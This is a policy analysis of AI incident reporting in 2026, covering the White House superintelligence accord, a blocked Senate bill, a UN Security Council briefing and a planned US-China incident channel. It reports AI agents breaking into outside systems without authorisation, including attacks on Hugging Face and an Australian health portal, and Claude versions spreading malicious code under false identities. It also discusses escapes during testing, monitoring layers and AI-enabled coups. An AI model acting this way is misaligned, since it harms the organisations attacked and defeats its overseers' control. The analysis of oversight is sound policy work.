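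Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that in mid-September OpenAI was the company most supportive of talks among Commerce Committee senators on a bipartisan bill. But OpenAI also had other reasons to want a federal law that month, when senators and foreign governments were demanding explanations for what its agents had done.

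A rule can burden some developers much more than others. An annual audit might cost a large company almost nothing relative to its revenue but put a small one out of business. Lawmakers can avoid that by applying the rule only above a high threshold of compute or capability. Open-weight models are a harder problem. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot monitor it or take it back, so a law that required developers to do either would in effect ban such models. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting powerful models to a few companies would make everyone depend on those companies, so one failure could affect many people at once.

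Racing ahead can concentrate power too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and that AI able to do their work would remove this check. They consider the danger especially great when only a small group has access to the most capable systems.

Their argument counts against some kinds of slowdown more than others. If a company stops releasing its models but keeps improving and using them internally, the gap between what it and everyone else can do grows. Delaying training does not widen that gap, and making a company wait before using its newest model in research could narrow it. A treaty would reduce companies' power but give a great deal of power to the American and Chinese governments, which would decide together who could train a model.

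### The accord of 29 September

Six days after Kratsios addressed the Security Council, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

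The document, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about a page long without the signatures. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, including the four layers of controls and audits that each company promises to set up.

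| Layer | What the company promises | Who would learn of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | The staff who run the controls |
| Internal checks | To empower a team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work and that somebody fixes any issues | That team |
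| External audit | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | The auditor and the board committee |
| Board oversight | To appoint an independent committee of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that issues are fixed | The committee |

One strength of the accord is that it covers training as well as deployment, so a company could not excuse an escape during a test by saying the model was never for sale. Another is its promise about hacking, which directly addresses the year's incidents. Mascellino notes that three of the six signatories had disclosed such cases, including four in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

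In the July incident, OpenAI's staff and leaders failed to act on early warnings, a weakness that the second and fourth layers address. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A separate checking team and a committee of directors would give such warnings two more routes past the executives responsible for the product, though what reached the committee would still depend on what employees chose to pass on.

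### No outside recipient and no penalty

The accord's published text does not require a company to report an incident to a government, another country, the organisation that a model has attacked, or anyone else outside the company and its auditor. It sets no deadline for reporting and does not define an incident. OpenAI could have complied with all four layers of the accord and still waited until September to tell Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal.

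The accord also has no penalties, and Mascellino writes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business claims, might be able to pursue a company that falsely said it had these controls. But the text does not specify how often an auditor must visit, what the auditor may see or whether anyone must publish the results, so a company could meet its promise with a very limited audit.

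The accord's four layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of independent directors. These checks failed at Enron, which had both an outside auditor and an audit committee. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of listed companies under a public oversight board and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The accord lacks the legal force that Congress added to corporate auditing.

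Companies sometimes keep voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on safety commitments that the Biden administration first obtained in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about half, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. The researchers counted only what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than their scores suggest. Undisclosed work would be just as hard to detect under the new accord, because it does not require publication.

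Anthropic's and OpenAI's autumn agreements with outside evaluators fit the third layer, but they are weak evidence that the accord changed anything, because both companies had promised to admit evaluators before it existed. The behavior of signatories that had made no such promise would be better evidence.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. This should trouble critics who think that regulation serves incumbents, since five of the largest AI developers and their main chip supplier would write the standards together. The same companies could capture a public regulator, but the regulator would at least have to publish its rules and defend them in court.

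Basu reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

### The bill that Cruz blocked

Earlier that day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried to pass a mandatory alternative. Roll Call reports that his bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

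Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill immediately unless a member objects. Cruz objected. The Senate did not vote, so the episode does not show how many senators would have supported the bill.

Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety but the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the growing variety of state laws, and was not satisfied with how Warner's bill handled this. He said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". His point about haste has some force, because the bill did not yet have a number. Cruz is working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on his own bill about catastrophic risks.

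Warner's bill would have made a difference in some of the summer's cases. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days after the alert of 19 July, so it would have met even the 72-hour deadline if that ran from the alert. It notified Australia on 10 September, which would have been too late under the 30-day rule if it had discovered that breach before 11 August. It is less clear whether the bill would have covered the use of the German wiki, because OpenAI regarded that as a research matter and might have argued that no safety or security incident had occurred.

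The 45-day review would not have covered the main model in the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Reports would go to an American board, so Australia would have heard sooner only if the board had decided to pass on the warning. Roll Call mentions no duty to do so.

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies approaching the largest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their value. Some Republicans also want binding rules. That day, Josh Hawley of Missouri cited national security in calling for mandatory testing of models before deployment. Two weeks earlier, he and Richard Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a bill of their own, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

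Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, attended the White House meeting and promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation.

### The secret framework and the prospect of a law

The administration can also review frontier models itself, but it has not made the terms public. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework under which the government gets priority access to frontier systems. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a partnership with innovators and promises to rapidly deploy "the best and safest tech".

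On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) supports the administration's aim of safe innovation but objects to a confidential process. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress were still pressing for the text on 6 October, a week after the accord. The framework may ask companies to report incidents to the government, but without the text, other countries cannot know whether the US government would be told about an incident that affected them.

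Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Washington is considering giving the accord legal force. The signatories wrote only that turning the four layers into law "may make sense" at some point. They set no date and named nobody to draft a bill.

Two months later, Amodei was still asking Congress for a federal law. His outline of 30 November includes outside evaluators, as the accord does, but it would also make companies disclose serious incidents and let the government block a model. Schatz had said in September that Congress should take up AI safety in the session after the November elections, or sooner if there was a catastrophe. But when reporters asked the president why the technology leaders could be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Even if the new Democratic majority in the House passed a bill, the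 Senate could reject it or the president could veto it.

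## The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and called the meeting. The Council is the UN body responsible for international peace and security, and its presidency rotates monthly among its 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats, and the other ten members serve two-year terms.

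The Council had already discussed AI in July 2023, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. China feared that AI would become a "runaway horse", while the United States was concerned about censorship. In September 2025 the members held a broad debate that ranged from sustainable development to weapons, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University.

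A French diplomatic source announced the planned meeting on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing (Lecourrier.vn, *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine*, 2026). Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired it. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), he says he called the meeting because of the attack on Hugging Face, which he describes as a French-American platform, and the cases at Anthropic. In those cases, versions of Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to distribute malicious code under false identities, although they were supposed to have no internet access.

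Barrot adds that these are only the incidents France had heard about, and that it would be naive to assume there were no others. If France, a nuclear power with large intelligence services, depends on companies to disclose their incidents, most other governments probably do too.

### What the four briefers asked for

Altman spoke in the Council chamber, while Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, was the fourth briefer. The table lists their requests on incidents, as Xinhua reports them.

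| Speaker | What to report | Who reports | Who receives it | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, on incidents | AI incidents, sorted into classes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Altman, on threats | New vulnerabilities and threats | Governments, operators of critical infrastructure, technical experts | The same groups | Confidential, through secure channels |
| Amodei | Incidents significant to global security | Not stated | Not stated, presumably other states | Not stated |
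| Bengio | Whatever meets a common definition of an AI incident | Not stated | A shared mechanism | Not stated |
| Delangue | Full records of what agents did | Companies | The global community | Public, or close to it |

Altman's request for classification matters because states cannot respond to every report in the same way, but it also matters who classifies the incidents. OpenAI treated its agents' use of the German wiki as a research matter and told outsiders nothing until journalists found out. This could happen again if companies classify their own incidents. The common definition Bengio proposed would move part of the decision about how to classify incidents from companies to governments.

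Amodei would set the highest threshold. His notification system would cover only incidents significant to global security, which would keep the number of notices small and might make governments more willing to accept it. But "significant" could refer to the harm an incident does or to what it reveals about a model. The summer's breach of the Australian health portal and attack on Hugging Face did little lasting damage, so neither clearly qualifies based on harm, although the attack on Hugging Face was a main reason for the meeting. Both could qualify based on what they reveal about a model.

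Delangue wanted companies to be required to share full agent traces, which record the steps an agent took, such as the commands it ran and the results it got, and often its reasoning. METR needed such records to correct OpenAI's first account of the July attack, so a short written report would not have been enough. But traces can contain working attack methods, passwords and private data that would be unsafe to publish straight away.

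Altman's secure channels and Delangue's open records would therefore be useful at different stages of an incident. Governments and possible victims need a confidential warning while a flaw is unfixed. Researchers can use the traces once engineers have fixed the flaw and removed the secrets from the records. Delangue has a commercial interest in openness because his company hosts open models, but the company was also the victim in July.

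None of the four requests, as Xinhua summarises them, specifies whether a company would report to its own government or directly to an international body. This is the main gap for reporting between states. In the Australian case, OpenAI contacted the foreign government directly.

The briefers asked for more than reporting. Altman wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. Xinhua's summary of his speech does not mention a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the most ambitious kind of agreement in his September essay.

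Bengio went further than the executives. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for licensing of frontier AI and rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. Licensing would also strengthen incident reporting, because a regulator could suspend the licence of a company that hid an incident. Without licences or fines, a notification system would depend on companies reporting voluntarily.

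### What the governments said

Barrot told the Council that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. This is close to Amodei's idea of pacing. 尚 and 谭 (2026) write in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, that he also urged countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism. Barrot compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age, when governments had to regulate a technology that was both useful and dangerous.

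The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments must ensure AI companies are transparent and must get better at preventing AI accidents. He accepted the executives' warnings, saying, "We cannot ignore them because they are right," according to Borenstein and Peltz. He promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to seek a single set of global safety standards.

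China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. This was consistent with China's earlier statements. At the 2025 debate, its vice foreign minister said that countries urgently needed a consensus on global AI governance, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). But the incidents that led to the 2026 meeting all involved American models, and all three executives ran American companies, so China could support transparency without disclosing anything about its own developers. Whether China reports an incident at a Chinese company would be a better test of that support.

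Russia's deputy representative agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Limiting it to governments would probably prevent a company or an evaluator such as METR from reporting directly to an international body, though governments could still collect reports at home and pass some of them on. A consensus rule would let any one country block the definition of an incident.

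The United States rejected any new structure for global governance. The five permanent members therefore disagreed about where rules should come from, although four of them accepted that some controls were necessary.

The meeting was a briefing, in which members make statements but do not vote on a text. Neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press reports a resolution, a joint statement or a date for another meeting. Five weeks later Barrot called the September meeting the first stage of an international effort at regulation that would take time but was "irréversible". On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Many governments could accept that principle without agreeing to report anything.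 Further agreement will not be easy in the G20, because it also works by consensus and has no permanent staff to receive reports.

### What the Council could do with a report

Article 35 of the UN Charter allows any member state to bring an incident to the Council. A company cannot, though the Council can invite its executives to speak. Putting a subject on the agenda takes nine of the 15 votes, and no country can veto the decision.

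Under Article 34, the Council can investigate any situation that might lead to friction between countries, to find out whether it is likely to endanger international peace. The Australian case would fit this description fairly easily, because an American company's agent got into a foreign government's systems. The Council could appoint experts and ask for OpenAI's logs. Lawyers disagree about whether states must cooperate with such an inquiry when the Council relies on Article 34 alone.

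Chapter VII gives the Council much stronger powers. If it decides under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force, and all UN members must carry out its decisions. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, so the threat does not have to come from a hostile state. It could make the same finding about a swarm of AI agents that no government controlled.

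However, any permanent member can veto a decision of this kind. The best-known frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a very serious incident is most likely to begin in one of those countries, and the Council could not act against either. It could still act if both agreed, for example against a smaller country hosting a dangerous system.

A permanent member can usually veto an investigation too, but the Council got around this in 1959, when it sent a subcommittee to gather information about fighting in Laos. The Soviet Union voted against it, but the other members treated the decision as procedural, so the veto did not apply. A Council that wanted to examine an AI incident over American objections could try the same thing. It would probably learn little, because the logs would be in the United States and the American government could refuse to help.

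The Secretary-General has a separate power under Article 99 to bring to the Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace. António Guterres used it in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. Two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. Article 99 can therefore make the Council discuss a matter but not adopt a decision. Guterres might well have been willing to use it for AI, since he named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats" in September. But his term ends on 31 December 2026, and no rule requires a company or government to tell the Secretary-General about an incident.

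### A duty for every state

The Council has sometimes used Chapter VII to make rules for all states. Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. States must also control the materials that such groups would need. The resolution bound all UN members at once, without each having to join it as they would a treaty.

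A similar resolution on AI could require each state to make developers on its territory report certain incidents to a national office by a deadline. The office would then have to warn any country the incident affected. Resolution 1373, which followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, already requires states to help prevent terrorist acts, including by giving other states early warning.

Resolution 1540 suggests that a legal duty does not guarantee prompt reports. The Council asked every state to describe its laws and controls within six months. Two years later, about 60 states had not sent a first report. A committee has followed up ever since and was still briefing the Council in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). The states' reports describe laws rather than events, so the committee has little experience with urgent warnings.

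An AI resolution would also be politically harder to pass than Resolution 1540, which left the permanent members' own weapons alone and dealt with groups that all five feared. A rule on frontier AI would apply mainly to American and Chinese companies. In 2004, several countries objected that a Council of 15 was making law for everybody else. They would have at least as much reason to object to rules on AI, a technology that many of them want for their own economies.

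Even a non-binding text can be hard to agree on. In September 2026 the Council prepared its first joint statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) mentions reportedly tense talks over its wording on technology and other issues. Such statements need the agreement of all 15 members, so the United States could also block one that only encouraged countries to report AI incidents.

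### What the Council lacks

The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before the meeting, examines how well the Council could handle AI in conflicts and identifies five gaps. The Council has no regular access to technical experts on AI, does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries, and struggles to establish who is responsible for an AI-enabled attack. It has not worked out when AI would amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39. It also makes little use of the rest of the UN's work on AI.

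The report is mainly about wars and deliberate attacks, but the gaps in expertise and attribution matter just as much for accidents. The Council was built to deal with actors who could be identified and whose conduct could be traced. In July, Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it. If the victim had been a government ministry and its country had gone straight to the Council, 15 diplomats would have had to discuss an unknown attacker without any staff able to examine the evidence, and some might have blamed a rival state.

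The objection that the Council is too slow is less convincing. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, wrote after the 2025 debate that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams, and the Council took 64 days to meet after OpenAI admitted its role in the July attack. But the Charter requires members to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, and the Council can meet within hours when its members want to. No member asked for an emergency session in July, and France waited until it held the presidency and foreign ministers were in New York.

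Confidentiality is a bigger problem. The most useful warnings come early, when a flaw is still unfixed or stolen model weights are still being moved between computers. A notice to the Council would reach 15 governments, some of them rivals of the country that sent it. An American official would be reluctant to tell Russia and China about an unfixed flaw in an American company's systems. The Council is therefore better placed to discuss a serious incident after a smaller technical group has assessed it.

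The center suggests regular briefings on AI, better use of the Council's existing experts, and work on how Article 39 applies. These steps would help the Council understand a report but would not oblige anyone to send one. The center does not recommend a new Council body for AI, because the permanent members do not agree enough to create one.

### Other places within the UN

The General Assembly, where every country has one vote and none has a veto, created two AI institutions in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the members, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel assesses research in an annual report and shorter briefs.

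One of those briefs, on AI agents and misalignment, appeared as the General Assembly opened in September. It described the July attack in some detail, which gave diplomats a common account shortly before the Council met. But it came too late to warn anybody, and the panel has no emergency staff or power to demand a company's logs. The panel would be better suited to maintaining the common definition that Bengio wants and looking for patterns in reports that others have collected. As co-chair, he is a prominent advocate for the panel's work, but his role could also make governments that dislike his call for licensing suspicious of the panel.

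The other institution is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments that companies, researchers and campaigners also attend. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet next in New York in 2027. Most countries are represented, so it would be a good place to agree on a reporting form or a list of incident classes. It could not handle incident notices, because an incident the week after one meeting would have to wait almost a year for the next.

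The UN already has a simpler tool for urgent contact. In May 2024 it opened a directory in which governments list the diplomats and technical staff to contact about a serious cyber incident. More than 100 countries have joined. Using the directory is voluntary, and it is meant for governments, not companies. But if OpenAI had told the American government about the Australian breach, officials could have used such a list to find the right person in Canberra. Adding contacts for AI incidents would cost little and would not require a new institution.

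Altman has favoured two more ambitious options. In New Delhi in February 2026 he proposed a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July he wanted a forum led by the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules.

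Under the second proposal, countries might report incidents to keep their access to American models, an incentive that a UN body could not easily match. But China would be unlikely to join an organisation led by its main competitor. The forum would then miss incidents at Chinese companies, and its warnings might not reach China. A UN agency could include both countries, but it would need a treaty or another agreement to give it real authority, and the American government has rejected new structures of this kind.

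The General Assembly could create a small technical office without American consent, as it did with the panel. There may be enough interest, since 128 of the 194 speeches in its September debate mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier. The Assembly could not force countries to send reports, but the office could accept them from victims, which would be useful when a developer had not noticed an incident or did not want to disclose it. In July, the office might have compared Hugging Face's report with reports from other services that the same agents had used, and found similar activity. It would still have needed OpenAI's logs to identify the source, and only OpenAI or the American government could have provided them.

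## The incident channel between the United States and China

Two days after the Security Council met, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up their own channel for AI incidents. China confirmed it the next day, 26 September. The channel avoids the main obstacle at the UN because it needs no new international body. It would also connect the two countries where the best-known frontier developers work. But each government described it in a single sentence, without explaining how anyone would use it.

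### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the poor result on mismatched delegations. They say the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards trade and politics. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead describes both delegations as generalists with no technical capacity or authority over frontier models, and gives this as the main reason the talks did not survive the change of US president in 2025.

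MacCarthy and Schonander trace the return to talks to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Bessent then spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments.

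Bessent proposed the incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the talks left out chip export controls. The talks were part of a round of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, suggests another motive. It retells a CNN report, published two days before the New York talks, about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The story shows how an AI error inside one country's armed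 forces could cause a clash with the other. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, and neither government has connected the case with the channel. CNN's report cannot have caused the talks, because Domino Theory had described plans for them earlier in the month.

### Two texts

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the relevant passages from both governments.

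| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super Intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's text does not use it. Since the administration uses the term for AI in general, the two names should cover the same incidents. The larger problem is that neither text defines an incident or names an office to call. The governments agreed to create a channel, but neither statement about it requires them to use it.

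Chinese negotiators knew about these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account, wrote that the negotiators had been short of time and planned to work on specifics in November. The article, republished by Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists what the two sides should settle: which events to report, how soon, and what information to share. It also lists what happens if one side fails to report, and settling that would make reporting a duty rather than a courtesy.

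Bessent has described a looser arrangement, in which either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If each government decides for itself which incidents are serious, it can withhold embarrassing ones. Huxiu considers this the main unresolved dispute, and expects China to resist any threshold that the United States sets alone.

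### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, does not mention the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but BigGo is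 a news aggregator, and the guardrails may be the same military agreement. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), the two leaders still disagreed about international rules.

It is unclear whether this meeting was the promised round of the dialogue. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) assumed in September that the "next exchange" meant the leaders' meeting. But five days after Shenzhen, Gilad Abiri still wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next round was due in November. Even if the leaders' meeting counted, its known result was a principle about weapons, and the questions about the channel remained open. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

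### Who would pick up

The most detailed designs come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. Its members would write shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry, while existing defence channels would deal with military AI.

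Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh offer provisional ideas for the notification part in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They would keep it voluntary and house it in civilian agencies, since military contacts tend to be the first to be disrupted in a political dispute. It would carry technical facts without addressing blame. Officials would also use it for routine exchanges to keep it in working order.

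| Open question | Indications from officials or state media | IAPS proposals |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Serious incidents (Bessent) | A sudden event involving an AI system that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Who answers in the US | Not stated; Bessent leads the talks | State Department, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Who answers in China | Not stated | Foreign Ministry, with the Cyberspace Administration |
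| How fast | "Prompt" (Bessent); a deadline to be agreed (Yuyuan Tantian) | Faster than existing hotlines; no figure |
| Whether notice is required | Possible consequences for not reporting (Yuyuan Tantian) | Voluntary |
| What follows | Not stated | Joint consultation and review |

The IAPS definition sets a high threshold. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would not have met it, and the attack on Hugging Face probably would not have either, since it did not require a large-scale response. A channel limited to emergencies that meet the definition would have gone unused for most of 2026. The routine exchanges therefore matter a good deal, because the two governments could use them to discuss near misses.

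The choice of hosts also matters, because an American who reached a Chinese diplomat might have to explain what an AI agent is before asking for help. In the United States, CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, has regular contact with the companies but only voluntary agreements with them, while the agencies that can give orders mostly lack people who know how to test a model. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". China has a similar problem, with many ministries involved and none clearly empowered to assess frontier risks.

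Neither government seems to have followed the IAPS suggestion about hosts. The Treasury, which has few AI staff, leads the dialogue on the American side. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would be. Its spokeswoman suggested asking the "competent" Chinese department, which she did not name (Wallstreetcn carried the exchange). That could mean that another body was in charge, or that nobody had settled the matter.

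MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay a modest exchange between technical experts, with no bargaining. In July they thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was more than anyone could reasonably expect. That view looks too pessimistic now, because Trump and Xi agreed to an incident channel two months later, though without red lines. More usefully, they suggest that the two sides promise to get in touch between scheduled meetings if something urgent happens, since experts who met regularly would already know the people they were calling.

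In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing recommends that the relevant agencies name emergency contact points, which could grow into a fuller crisis system. Two lists of names and telephone numbers would take little negotiation and would settle the most basic open question, which is whom to call. Xiao also wants scientists from both countries to be able to meet without risking their careers or future travel.

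Xiao warned against imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders met anyway. That is only mildly encouraging, because presidents rarely cancel a summit at three days' notice and ministries can easily postpone a meeting of engineers.

### Earlier lines and unanswered calls

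China and the United States have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998. Elmgren and Koh report that American calls on it went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan in April 2001.

The United States described both events as accidents, but the two governments still did not talk readily about them. An AI channel, which is also meant for accidents that neither government wants, could face the same problem. Many Chinese people did not believe that the bombing was a mistake, and when the public doubts an explanation, leaders who take the call can appear to accept it.

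The two defence ministries have had their own telephone link since 2008. Elmgren and Koh write that a call requires 48 hours' notice, and that China left the link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. In both cases China was showing its displeasure, and no technical fault prevented a conversation.

The closest precedent in subject matter is a cybercrime hotline that Barack Obama and Xi agreed to in 2015. It was part of a ministerial dialogue that had met three times by the end of 2016. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a new one, which met once and then lapsed. The Geneva talks on AI also ended after a change of president. Both arrangements depended on officials who left, and neither had permanent staff to continue the work.

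Calls between the two countries sometimes work. In October 2020, after intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to reassure him. The two already knew each other, and Milley could speak for American forces, which few officials could do for a private company's AI agents.

Godek and Elmgren think dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The maritime agreement fits this description, yet China cancelled its meetings in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and officers did not meet again until April 2024. The agreement lasted in the sense that the two sides could resume meetings under it. Such meetings are useful for learning from past incidents, but they can't help someone who needs an answer during a 20-month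 gap.

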